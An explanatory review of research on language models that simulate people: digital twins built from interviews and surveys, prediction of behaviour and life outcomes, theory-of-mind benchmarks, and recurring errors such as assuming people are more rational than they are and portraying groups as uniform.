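A method that uses no information about the individual already scores 0.75, so 0.87 is less impressive than it sounds. A more informative scale would set 0% at the score from always guessing the most common answer and 100% at the person's consistency in repeating their own answers. On that scale, the model scores 5% when given demographics, 50% when given the interview, and 67% when given both the interview and the survey.

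The benefit comes mostly from the facts in the interview rather than from how people talk. Replacing each transcript with bullet points lowered accuracy only to 68.7%, and deleting a random 80% of the transcript lowered it to 67.1%. Participants state some answers outright in the interview, and the model can infer others. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

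The interviews didn't help with the money games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions were off by 0.28 on average with the interview and 0.27 with demographics alone. Using the average choice as the prediction for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants' choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by only 0.21, so people were consistent enough for better predictions to be possible. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express, but not how those values affect their choices when money or reputation is at stake.

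Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### Digital twins built from questionnaires

A questionnaire is cheaper than an interview and easier to share with other researchers. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia and Gui, 2025) provides the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions, which took each person about 2.4 hours. The questions cover personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and well-known experiments. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that digital twins built from these answers had an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 when divided by the consistency of people's own answers.

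In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. The people's digital twins, built with GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
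| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. Random answers score 0.629, so the 0.72 reported for the original twins is only about 0.09 higher than chance.

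Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographics raised accuracy by only 0.002, which could be due to chance. It raised the correlation by 0.05. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the predictions account for, so the full twins account for roughly 4% and the demographic ones for roughly 2%. (The model with no personal information has a correlation above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

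Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Two people with the same demographics rate how much they lack control over their lives. One answers 2 and the other 4. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both. Given their earlier answers as well, it predicts 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one point, but the model now correctly predicts who feels less in control.

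They also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any setup was 0.232. Gupta (2026) covered the study for Science News in September under the headline *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*. The individual results alone don't quite support that headline, because much behavioural research needs only averages. But the twins also did poorly on averages, which were typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human ones, about as accurate as asking eight to ten people.

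### Why the two projects seem to disagree

Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between the personality scores their interview simulations predicted and people's real scores, about four times the average correlation that Peng and colleagues found. Much of this gap comes from how the two teams calculate the correlation. Park and colleagues correlate each person's predicted and real scores across five traits, while Peng and colleagues correlate the predicted and real answers to each question across people.

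The correlation across traits can be high even if the model can't tell people apart. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model that predicts the same typical profile for everyone will match the pattern of most people's scores. In Park and colleagues' results, simulations given only demographics had a correlation of 0.73, although their average error was no smaller than if they had predicted the average score for everyone. The correlation across people is the one needed for predicting which patient will stop taking a medicine or which voter will stay at home.

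There is also a real difference between the results, since personal information raised accuracy by nine percentage points in one project and hardly at all in the other. The newer model can't be the main reason, because the interviews also greatly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1, in 2024. A likelier reason is the choice of questions. The General Social Survey asks about subjects such as race relations and religion, and the interviews covered people's life stories and their views on social issues. The new twin studies asked about subjects such as hiring by algorithm and the creativity of ideas, but more than half of each twin's data came from personality tests. If so, a long file on someone mainly helps predict things closely related to what is in it.

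### Records of what people did

Surveys mostly measure what people say, usually over a short period. Park and colleagues tested their participants' consistency over only two weeks, and on 108 of 131 survey questions the participants were more consistent than earlier estimates from panels surveyed two years apart. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) sets a harder test, in which a model must use Dutch panel members' answers from before 2023 to predict their later ones.

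*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of behaviour using a benchmark called OmniBehavior. The benchmark was built from three months of records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The records contain 2.12 million interactions, including watching, searching, buying and arguing with customer service. The model receives a user's profile, history and current situation, such as a video, and predicts what the user will do.

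For yes-or-no actions like pressing "like", the benchmark uses the F1 score, because accuracy would reward a model for predicting that nobody ever does anything. Suppose a user likes 10 of 100 videos. A model that always predicts "no" is 90% accurate, but its F1 score is 0. A second model predicts 20 likes and gets 6 right, so 30% of its predicted likes are correct (its precision) and it finds 60% of the real ones (its recall). The F1 score combines the two:

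F1 = 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.40

Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had the highest overall score of the eleven models, at 44.55 out of 100. The overall score combines F1 scores with scores for watching time and written messages. Three human annotators with the same information averaged 56.11 on a sample of the tasks.

A user's own history mattered much more here than personal data did in the twin studies. With that history, the open model Qwen3-235B ranked a case where the user acted above one where they didn't 67% of the time. This fell to 52% without any history and to 49% with another user's history, which is no better than chance. But more history didn't consistently improve scores when Chen and colleagues increased the amount of text in the prompt from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens.

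### Predicting lives years ahead

The best-known test of long-range prediction, the Fragile Families Challenge, didn't use language models. In it, 160 teams received data on American children from birth to age 9 and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The data came from home visits and surveys of parents, teachers and the children. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best prediction of grades had an R² of 0.19, from 12,942 pieces of information per child.

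R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of predicting the average)

An R² of 0.19 means the model's squared error was 81% of the squared error from predicting the average grade for every child. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, so nine years of detailed data reduced the typical error by only 10%.

Grades weren't the only outcome that was hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same family study to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen models did no better than predicting the average. The models did better mostly on outcomes that change slowly or predictably, such as height (R² of 0.62) and household income (0.53). A simple regression on the single best predictor usually did almost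 as well as the best of the thousands of models.

Language models might do better, since they can use text that conventional methods handle badly. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The result in its title is a real success, but cognitive ability and education are probably easier to predict than an eviction, which can result from a single job loss.

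### How much of the error could a better model remove?

Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Y is the outcome, X is the information about the person and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right is irreducible error, the variance in outcomes among people with identical records. The second is learning error, the squared difference between the prediction and those people's average outcome. Suppose children with identical records have an average grade of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and a model predicts 2.8 for all of them. The irreducible error is 0.36 and the learning error is 0.04, so even the best possible model, which would predict 3.0, would reduce the total error by only a tenth.

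The team interviewed 40 of the families to find out where the irreducible error comes from. An algorithm had predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, but he reported 1.75. He had attended online school from the basement that term and often played video games there, which no data from age 9 could have revealed. A girl they call Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when she was young. The survey had no questions about such neighbours. The error in the prediction for her was irreducible only with that survey's data, and a long interview might have reduced it.

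The 160 teams made very similar errors, which *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) takes as a sign that some people are hard to predict by any method. This is plausible, but the teams also shared the same data, and 2,121 training cases are very few for learning how thousands of facts combine. The similar errors therefore can't show how much error would remain with any method, though they suggest that another algorithm of the same kind wouldn't help much.

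In OmniBehavior, more of the error clearly comes from the models. Annotators given the same information scored about 12 points higher, so models should be able to improve by at least that much if the annotators' sample of tasks was typical. The annotators also made mistakes when searching the long histories, so the highest achievable score is probably above theirs.

People's consistency roughly limits how accurately a model can predict their survey answers. In Park and colleagues' study, people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time when retested, but a model's accuracy can be higher than that. If a woman says yes to a question 90% of the time, she will give the same answer twice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. In general, the highest possible accuracy lies between the retest figure and its square root, here 79.5%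 and about 89%, provided people aren't just remembering their earlier answers.

The best simulation, at 72.8%, was therefore about 7 to 16 points below the limit, and people's inconsistency accounted for the other 11 to 20 points of its error. Some of the avoidable error came from the model, since a smaller open model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2% with the same interviews and surveys. Closing the rest of the gap may require facts about the person that are in neither the interview nor the survey.

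## Can models work out what people think, feel and intend?

Most current models can say what a character in a short story knows or believes. They are much worse at using that belief to predict what the character will do next or to judge whether she acted reasonably, although a simple reminder often helps.

### What a false-belief story tests

The classic test of theory of mind uses a story in which someone believes something false. For example, Ben's sister moves his phone from the kitchen table to a drawer while he is out. A tester can ask where the phone is (in the drawer), where Ben thinks it is (on the table) and where he will look first (on the table). The first question checks that the model has followed the story. The other two require an answer based on what Ben knows rather than on where the phone actually is.

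The test works only if Ben's belief is false. If the phone had stayed on the table, a model that ignored Ben and reported the phone's location would get all three questions right.

Harder versions test beliefs about other people's beliefs. Suppose Ben watched through the window, unnoticed, as his sister moved the phone from the table to the drawer. He knows the phone is in the drawer, but she thinks he still believes it is on the table. A question about what she thinks he believes is called second-order. The HiToM benchmark includes questions up to the fourth order.

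### Early success and the altered stories

In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could pass such tests without being trained for them. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it got 93% of the tasks right, about as many as a nine-year-old. Under stricter controls, even the newer GPT-4 reached only the level of a six- or seven-year-old.

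Tomer Ullman replied the same year that small changes to the stories, which no human reader would find difficult, made GPT-3 fail. In Ben's story, for example, his sister could call out to him that she has put the phone in the drawer. Ben will now look there, but a model that has only learned how these stories usually end will still answer "the table".

Ullman's stories have been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) therefore wrote new stories on the same principles. They found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, handled altered stories and prompts better than other models did. They doubt that this reflects a new kind of social reasoning, partly because earlier evidence suggests that reasoning training mainly helps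 a model find answers it could already reach some of the time.

James Strachan and colleagues broadened the comparison with people in 2024 by using five kinds of test. One was the Strange Stories test, in which characters say things they don't literally mean, such as sarcastic remarks or white lies. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 did about as well as human adults on this test, or better.

### Broader tests and newer models

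Newer benchmarks cover more than misplaced objects. ToMBench has eight kinds of task in English and Chinese, and people score 85.4% on it. ToMATO uses conversations between characters with private thoughts. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on both benchmarks and on HiToM. Four of those models are shown here.

| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
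|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 74.7% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4% | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.9% | 74.9% | 80.1% |

The reasoning models did slightly better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO, and their results on HiToM were mixed. Raising o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest cut its HiToM score from 83.8% to 69.3%. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation harms social reasoning.

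Many of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses on HiToM may instead have run out of space before the model reached an answer. Where they could, Gong and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English, and the wrong responses cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. This would also explain why making Qwen3-8B stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and answer raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%.

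FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave, so a character can miss part of what was said. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on part of this benchmark. Luna got 97.7% of the factual control questions right but only 24.2% of the questions about beliefs, where guessing between the two options would get 50%. It usually chose the wrong option, probably because it answered as if the character had heard the whole conversation. Luna is a low-cost model and was run at low reasoning effort, so stronger models may do much better.

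### Stating a belief and using it

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, designed a benchmark to separate knowing what someone believes from using that knowledge. It has 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
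- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- She paid. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The story leaves out that Mary can't see the mould, so the model has to infer this from the closed can. The other stories involve things like second-hand goods with hidden flaws, locked devices and cheating that nobody saw. Models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human checkers all accepted in every respect.

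Each question has two options, so guessing gets 50%. The table gives accuracy for some of the 21 models, which date from 2023 to August 2025.

| Model | Aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
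| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 almost always answered correctly that the character didn't know. It still predicted the wrong action in more than a third of the stories and labelled reasonable behaviour unreasonable in 60%. People answered the same questions for 50 of the stories, and their accuracy fell much less from one question to the next.

One of GPT-4o's mistakes shows how this happens. In the story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would be concerned mainly about safety and would call animal control. Its reasoning left out that the neighbour can't see the snake.

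An error like this matters when a model has to assign blame. Gu and colleagues give the example of a woman whose husband dies after eating contaminated carrots she packed for his lunch. Whether she did wrong depends on whether she knew they were contaminated. A model that scores 10% on the third question would usually blame her even if she didn't know.

### How much of the gap is real?

SimpleToM's design probably exaggerates the contrast between the first question and the other two. The main character is always unaware, so the right answer to the first question is always "no", and a model that always answers "no" would score 100%. The right answer to the third is always that the action was reasonable, so a model that tends to judge actions unreasonable whenever a story mentions mould or snakes will score close to zero. Adding stories in which Mary can see the mould would show whether models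 distinguish the two situations.

The wording of the third question is a less likely cause. "Reasonable" could mean sensible given what Mary knew, or sensible given the facts. But Gu and colleagues tried several wordings on three models, and no model scored above 30% with any wording.

Reminders work much better. When the prompt included the first question and the model's own answer to it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on actions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgements. GPT-4o also improved, but got only 42.2% of the judgements right. Adding an instruction to think carefully about what each person is aware of brought the average over all three questions to 94–97% for the three models that Gu and colleagues tried. These models can therefore do the reasoning when told what to consider, but a person asking for advice is unlikely to supply the reminder.

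Chung and colleagues tested Jev, a model that only chooses between given options, on 200 SimpleToM stories. It predicted 65.0% of the actions correctly at first, 80.5% when the prompt included the question about awareness, and 88.5% when the prompt also included Jev's answer to it. Because the question alone helped so much, a good part of the difficulty seems to be noticing that the character's knowledge matters. Jev's confidence was also a poor guide to whether it was right on SimpleToM. Across all three kinds of question, 35% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, compared with 2% on ToMATO.

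In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tried to close the gap in three small open models. A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about actions from 28.9% to 63.2%, and a little extra training on a similar question brought it to 69.7%. Showing the model a similar question with its answer raised accuracy on actions to 66.0% but lowered accuracy on questions about judgements from 26.2% to 14.0%.

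They also looked for the gap on other benchmarks. It was between 21 and 72 percentage points on SimpleToM but under 9 points for every model on OpenToM, and on DynToM one model did better on the harder questions. The difficulty may therefore be greatest in stories like SimpleToM's, which give the reader a striking fact that the character has no way of knowing.

There is less evidence on 2026 models. Chung and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Luna got 87.2% right on awareness but only 31.0% on actions and judgements combined. GPT-5 averaged 52.2% on that combined measure in the earlier test. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 90.2% on awareness and 55.4% on actions and judgements. Luna ran at low effort and DeepSeek without reasoning, so these results don't show how well the best reasoning models would do.

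Comparisons between the two tests are also unreliable. The same version of GPT-3.5 got 36.5% of the awareness questions right in one and 89.6% in the other. Chung and colleagues used only a quarter of the questions, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap, and the prompts probably matter a great deal.

### Feelings and disputed answers

Models score well on most questions about emotion. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on 8,513 multiple-choice questions based on 46 kinds of psychological test. Most scores on emotions, desires and non-literal speech were between 80% and 95%. The models did worst on questions about what another person can see or sense, with a median score of about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. However, they had to answer immediately, and it is hard to imagine a room from someone else's position without working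 it through.

The same model can look good or mediocre at understanding emotions, depending on the test. In Chung and colleagues' results, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 90.9% of the emotion questions in CogToM, 79.7% of those in ToMATO and 68.0% of those in ToMBench.

Part of the reason may be how each benchmark decides which answers are correct. GPT-5.1 wrote most of CogToM's questions, and pairs of graduate students answered them independently. Where the students' answers differed from GPT-5.1's, an expert revised or discarded the question. This makes the test cleaner, but it removes many of the cases in which sensible people would read a feeling differently, and it may favour GPT-5.1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in ToMATO, models play the characters and write down each character's thoughts before the character speaks. The correct answer about a character's feelings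 therefore comes from a model, so a good score may partly reflect how well models interpret text written by other models.

People also disagree about the answers. Chung and colleagues had three annotators answer 270 questions from nine benchmarks, covering beliefs, intentions and emotions. On average, two annotators gave the same answer 82% of the time. For 90 of the questions, the annotators also saw a reason for each option. On 30 of these, at least one annotator accepted both an option other than the official answer and the reason given for it. A model that scores 85% may therefore be losing some marks on questions with more than one defensible answer.

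Chung and colleagues also checked 249 questions that Jev had answered correctly. At least two of the three annotators chose the same answer on 219 of them, and that answer always matched the official one. But questions that a model gets right are probably clearer than average, so this is weak evidence about the other questions.

### A general ability or a familiar kind of story?

Critics argue that a model can do well on these tests by recognising the format. SimpleToM offers some support for this, since three of the strongest models judged behaviour more accurately when the story involved a misleading container, as in a well-known psychology test where a sweet packet holds something else. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for difficult new stories. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did only slightly better than chance on the stories it found. Because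 the program looks for difficult stories, these results show that weaknesses exist but not how common they are.

A second objection is that answering questions about a story differs from dealing with people. Matthew Riemer and colleagues call the first skill literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind. *EnactToM* (2026) measures both in simulated agents that must complete tasks together. On its hard tasks, a Gemini Pro model scored 63.3% on the literal measure and 6.7% on the functional one. But on the standard tasks it scored 27.5% on the literal measure and 39.2% on the functional one, so a model can sometimes act well without answering the questions well.

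*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game instead of stories. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a baker and the other a chemist, and the words are "bread", "molecule", "mixture" and "water". If each knows the other's profession, the natural choice is "mixture", which suits both. If the chemist knows the other player is a baker but the baker knows nothing about the chemist, both should choose "bread". If neither knows anything about the other, the best choice is the neutral word, "water".

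Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations. In the second, most of the other 13 models did so only 20% to 30% of the time, usually because the better-informed player did not account for how little the other one knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at a task quite unlike the old stories is good evidence that not every model merely recognises them. The evidence is limited, because there were only ten word lists and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them itself, so its own associations may have suited them unusually well.

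Results from other games are mixed. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 formed accurate beliefs about its opponents in rock-paper-scissors, no matter how many steps ahead those opponents reasoned, while a DeepSeek model couldn't adjust to them. But GPT-5 had a record of each opponent's earlier moves and may have found patterns in it without considering what the opponent was thinking. In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, which uses a word game, reasoning models did significantly worse than older models on tests of theory of mind.

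Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They argue that a model has theory of mind only if it has a consistent picture, across different situations, of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. By that standard, correct answers about beliefs aren't enough if the model's predictions of behaviour don't fit them, as happened in SimpleToM. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a milder form of this mismatch in the word game. When neither player knew the other's profession, it often failed to choose the neutral word unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew.

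## Which mistakes about people recur across tests?

Language models tend to predict that people will be more rational than they are, and to describe the members of a group as more alike than they are. They are also less accurate about people outside the West, give flattering answers to personality questionnaires, and sometimes change their answers when the options appear in a different order. Some of these errors reflect inaccuracies in what the models have learned about people, while others come from how researchers ask the question and are often easier to fix.

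### Predicting rational choices

Psychologists often test rationality with gambles. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each payoff times its probability, so a 50% chance of $20 has an expected value of $10. Someone who always follows expected value would choose this gamble over a certain $9, but many people would take the $9.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used 9,831 choices between gambles, each made by at least 15 people, to test how well five models from 2024 could predict what a person would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step first, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated with it at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with what people chose.

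Liu and colleagues got similar results when they also asked the models what percentage of people would choose each option. This check matters because a model that has to name one option will name the likelier one, even if it knows that 35% of people would choose the other, and that could exaggerate the mistake. The models did seem to expect people to be more rational than they are, and asking for percentages didn't correct this, although it helps a lot with survey questions.

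Leaving out the step-by-step reasoning didn't help much either. It made the predictions follow expected value less closely, but also correlate less with people's choices. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed not to use the probabilities at all. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to human choices when the prompt asked what monkeys, rather than people, would choose, so the model could apparently make less rational predictions but didn't make them for people.

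### Too clever for the game?

Results from the guessing game, in which the guess closest to a set fraction of the average wins, suggest the same thing but are easy to misread. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) had five models from 2024 and 2025 play against opponents described to them, and compared their guesses with people's guesses in earlier experiments. When the fraction was two-thirds, real students had guessed 36.7 on average, while the models' averages ranged from 2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick to 22.2 for GPT-4o mini.

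When the winning number was two-thirds of the average guess, the students averaged 36.7. That makes the winning number about 24.5, and GPT-4o mini's typical guess was much closer to it than the typical student's. When the fraction was one-half, the students averaged 27.1, which makes the winning number about 13.5, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 12.7. *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, an HSE University announcement, nevertheless concludes that models often lose because they play "too smart".

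The prompt also left unclear whether the model should imitate a student or try to beat students. It asked what number the model would choose, but told the model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents. When the fraction is two-thirds, a model imitating a student should guess about 37, while a model trying to beat students should guess about 24. Llama's guesses were far too low for either purpose, but some of the other models' guesses look reasonable for a player trying to win.

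Describing the opponents in more detail did change the guesses. With a fraction of one-half, Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 5.4 on average against people who score well on a test of careful thinking and 21.0 against people who score badly. So a model that overestimates "students" can still adjust when the prompt indicates that its opponents reason less carefully.

Some of the models' apparent rationality may be a general tendency to underreact. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reran experiments from operations management, including one in which participants forecast the next day's demand. In a stable market, an ideal forecaster ignores a one-day jump in sales, but people added 59% of the jump to their next forecast. Every model reacted less than people did, which looks more rational. In an unstable market, the ideal was to add 94% of the jump, and people added 89%. The models again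 reacted less than people, but this time that put them further from the ideal.

### Inferring what someone likes

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, inferring what people like from what they choose. Someone picks a set of candies that includes candy X, and the model judges how strongly this suggests a liking for X. The choice is strong evidence if the person passed up two other candies together to take X, and very weak evidence if nothing else was on offer.

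The rational way to make this inference starts from an assumption about how people choose:

P(option j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

Uⱼ is the total value the person places on everything in option j. If one candy is worth 2 to her and another is worth 1, she takes the first with a probability of e²/(e² + e), or 73%. Bayes' rule then works from her actual choice back to her values, giving more weight to those that would have made that choice likely.

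When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking of 47 such choices had a correlation of 0.95 with the rational method's ranking and 0.97 with people's. When the items were electric shocks instead of candies, the correlation with people's rankings fell to 0.87. The model resembles people here because people also assume that others are rational.

This agreement doesn't show that the inferences are correct. The choosers were imaginary, so the study could compare the models with human observers but not with anyone's real preferences. If a man who is trying to quit smoking buys cigarettes after a bad day, a model and a human observer might agree that he wants to smoke, even though he would say he wants to quit. A system that learns people's wishes from their choices could make this mistake many times.

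### Are newer models more realistic about people?

Newer models tend to be even more rational when they choose for themselves. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount, and measured the guaranteed amount at which each model was indifferent. That amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts in the test as following expected value (10 tokens) exactly. Claude Opus 5 was an exception and tended to be more cautious.

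*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same gambles. The choices of the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with maximising expected value, while the people's choices correlated at 0.14. The gambles resembled classic ones that lead people away from expected value, so the difference is probably smaller in everyday decisions.

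Neither study asked the models to predict what people would do. A model that follows expected value in its own answers might still correctly predict that people buy lottery tickets, just as an economist might. The results are therefore a warning mainly for researchers who treat a model's own answers as human ones.

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested whether language models could predict people's choices. A chatbot gave 1,648 people decisions known to produce two biases. In a framing effect, people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. In status quo bias, they favour whatever is already in place. Some participants first had a mentally demanding conversation with the chatbot, which strengthened the biases in some tasks. Models then predicted each person's choice from demographics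 and the conversation.

The GPT-4 family predicted these choices better than GPT-5 did and reproduced the biases more accurately, so a newer model can be worse at predicting irrational choices. But the models did reproduce the biases, including the effect of the demanding conversation, which shows that they don't always predict that people will act rationally. Psychology textbooks describe both biases, which may make them easier to predict than an ordinary lapse of judgement.

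The trend also depends on the kind of question. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but often more rational ones on tasks about beliefs.

One possible remedy is to add emotion, since fear and anger affect how people gamble. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling a small Qwen model to feel afraid. Fear makes people more cautious, but the model stopped gambling altogether, even when the wording suggested only mild fear. Changing the model's internal activity instead of its prompt produced more realistic shifts, but these were smaller and less reliable.

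### Groups as outsiders imagine them

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested whether a model playing a member of a group sounds like a member or like an outsider imitating one. They recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities, including Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. Group members answered open questions for themselves, and outsiders answered as if they belonged to the group. Four models from 2023 gave 100 answers for each identity, which the team compared with both sets of human answers.

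One question was what it is like to have that identity in America today. The team compared answers from four models using six measures of similarity, for a total of 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to group members' in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 was giving a visually impaired person's view of immigration, its answer focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. The models did not show this tendency on the narrower task of judging whether a message was offensive.

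Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text. Most people don't mention their race or eyesight when they write about immigration. Text that mentions a group often comes from people outside it, so a model given the group's name draws on what outsiders write.

The instruction may also play a part, because the models and the outsiders had to speak as someone else, while group members spoke for themselves. Someone asked to play a blind voter will naturally mention blindness, which an actual blind voter has no reason to do.

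When the prompt used a name common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", the models' answers often moved closer to those of Black men. Names helped less for White men and women, and they can't show that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision. Fuller descriptions can also help. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, notes that simulations built from long interviews had smaller gaps between political, racial and gender groups than simulations built from demographics.

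### Groups whose members all agree

The same study found that models portray groups as too uniform. The models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure and for nearly every group. When the team sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. Asked about being non-binary, models repeatedly described how hard it is when others ignore one's pronouns. Human participants also described disagreements over who counts as non-binary, and one used both "he" and "they".

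Making the models' word choice more random didn't fix this. At the highest setting tested, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did. This lack of variation, called variance compression, also appears in the 2026 models in BehaviorBench.

The uniformity can be extreme. In an early study, *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) gave 14 psychology studies to GPT-3.5 about 1,000 times each. In six of them, at least 99% of the answers to a central question were identical, so there was too little variation to analyse. One of these questions offered $50 or a kiss from a favourite film star, and GPT-3.5 chose the kiss in all 1,040 runs.

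Much of this happened because the researchers didn't describe a different person in each run. In effect, they asked one respondent the same question a thousand times, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 would predict that everyone prefers the kiss.

Uniform answers also distort effect sizes. In one of the studies, people judge an expensive scarf to be a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even if the coat costs more. The effect was 0.78 standard deviations in a large human sample and 9.25 in GPT-3.5. When answers barely vary, the standard deviation is tiny, so even a modest difference looks enormous when measured this way.

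Models can exaggerate differences between political parties in a similar way. Suppose 60% of one party's voters and 40% of the other's support a policy. If a model gives every simulated voter the most common answer in their party, support becomes 100% in one party and 0% in the other. The difference grows from 20 points to 100, even though the model is right about which way each party leans. Asking for the percentage in each party avoids this particular error, because the model can then report a divided party.

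### People outside the West

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (a correlation of −0.70). The team concluded that GPT mostly resembles people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Because these qualities usually go together, a comparison of countries can't show which of them matters most.

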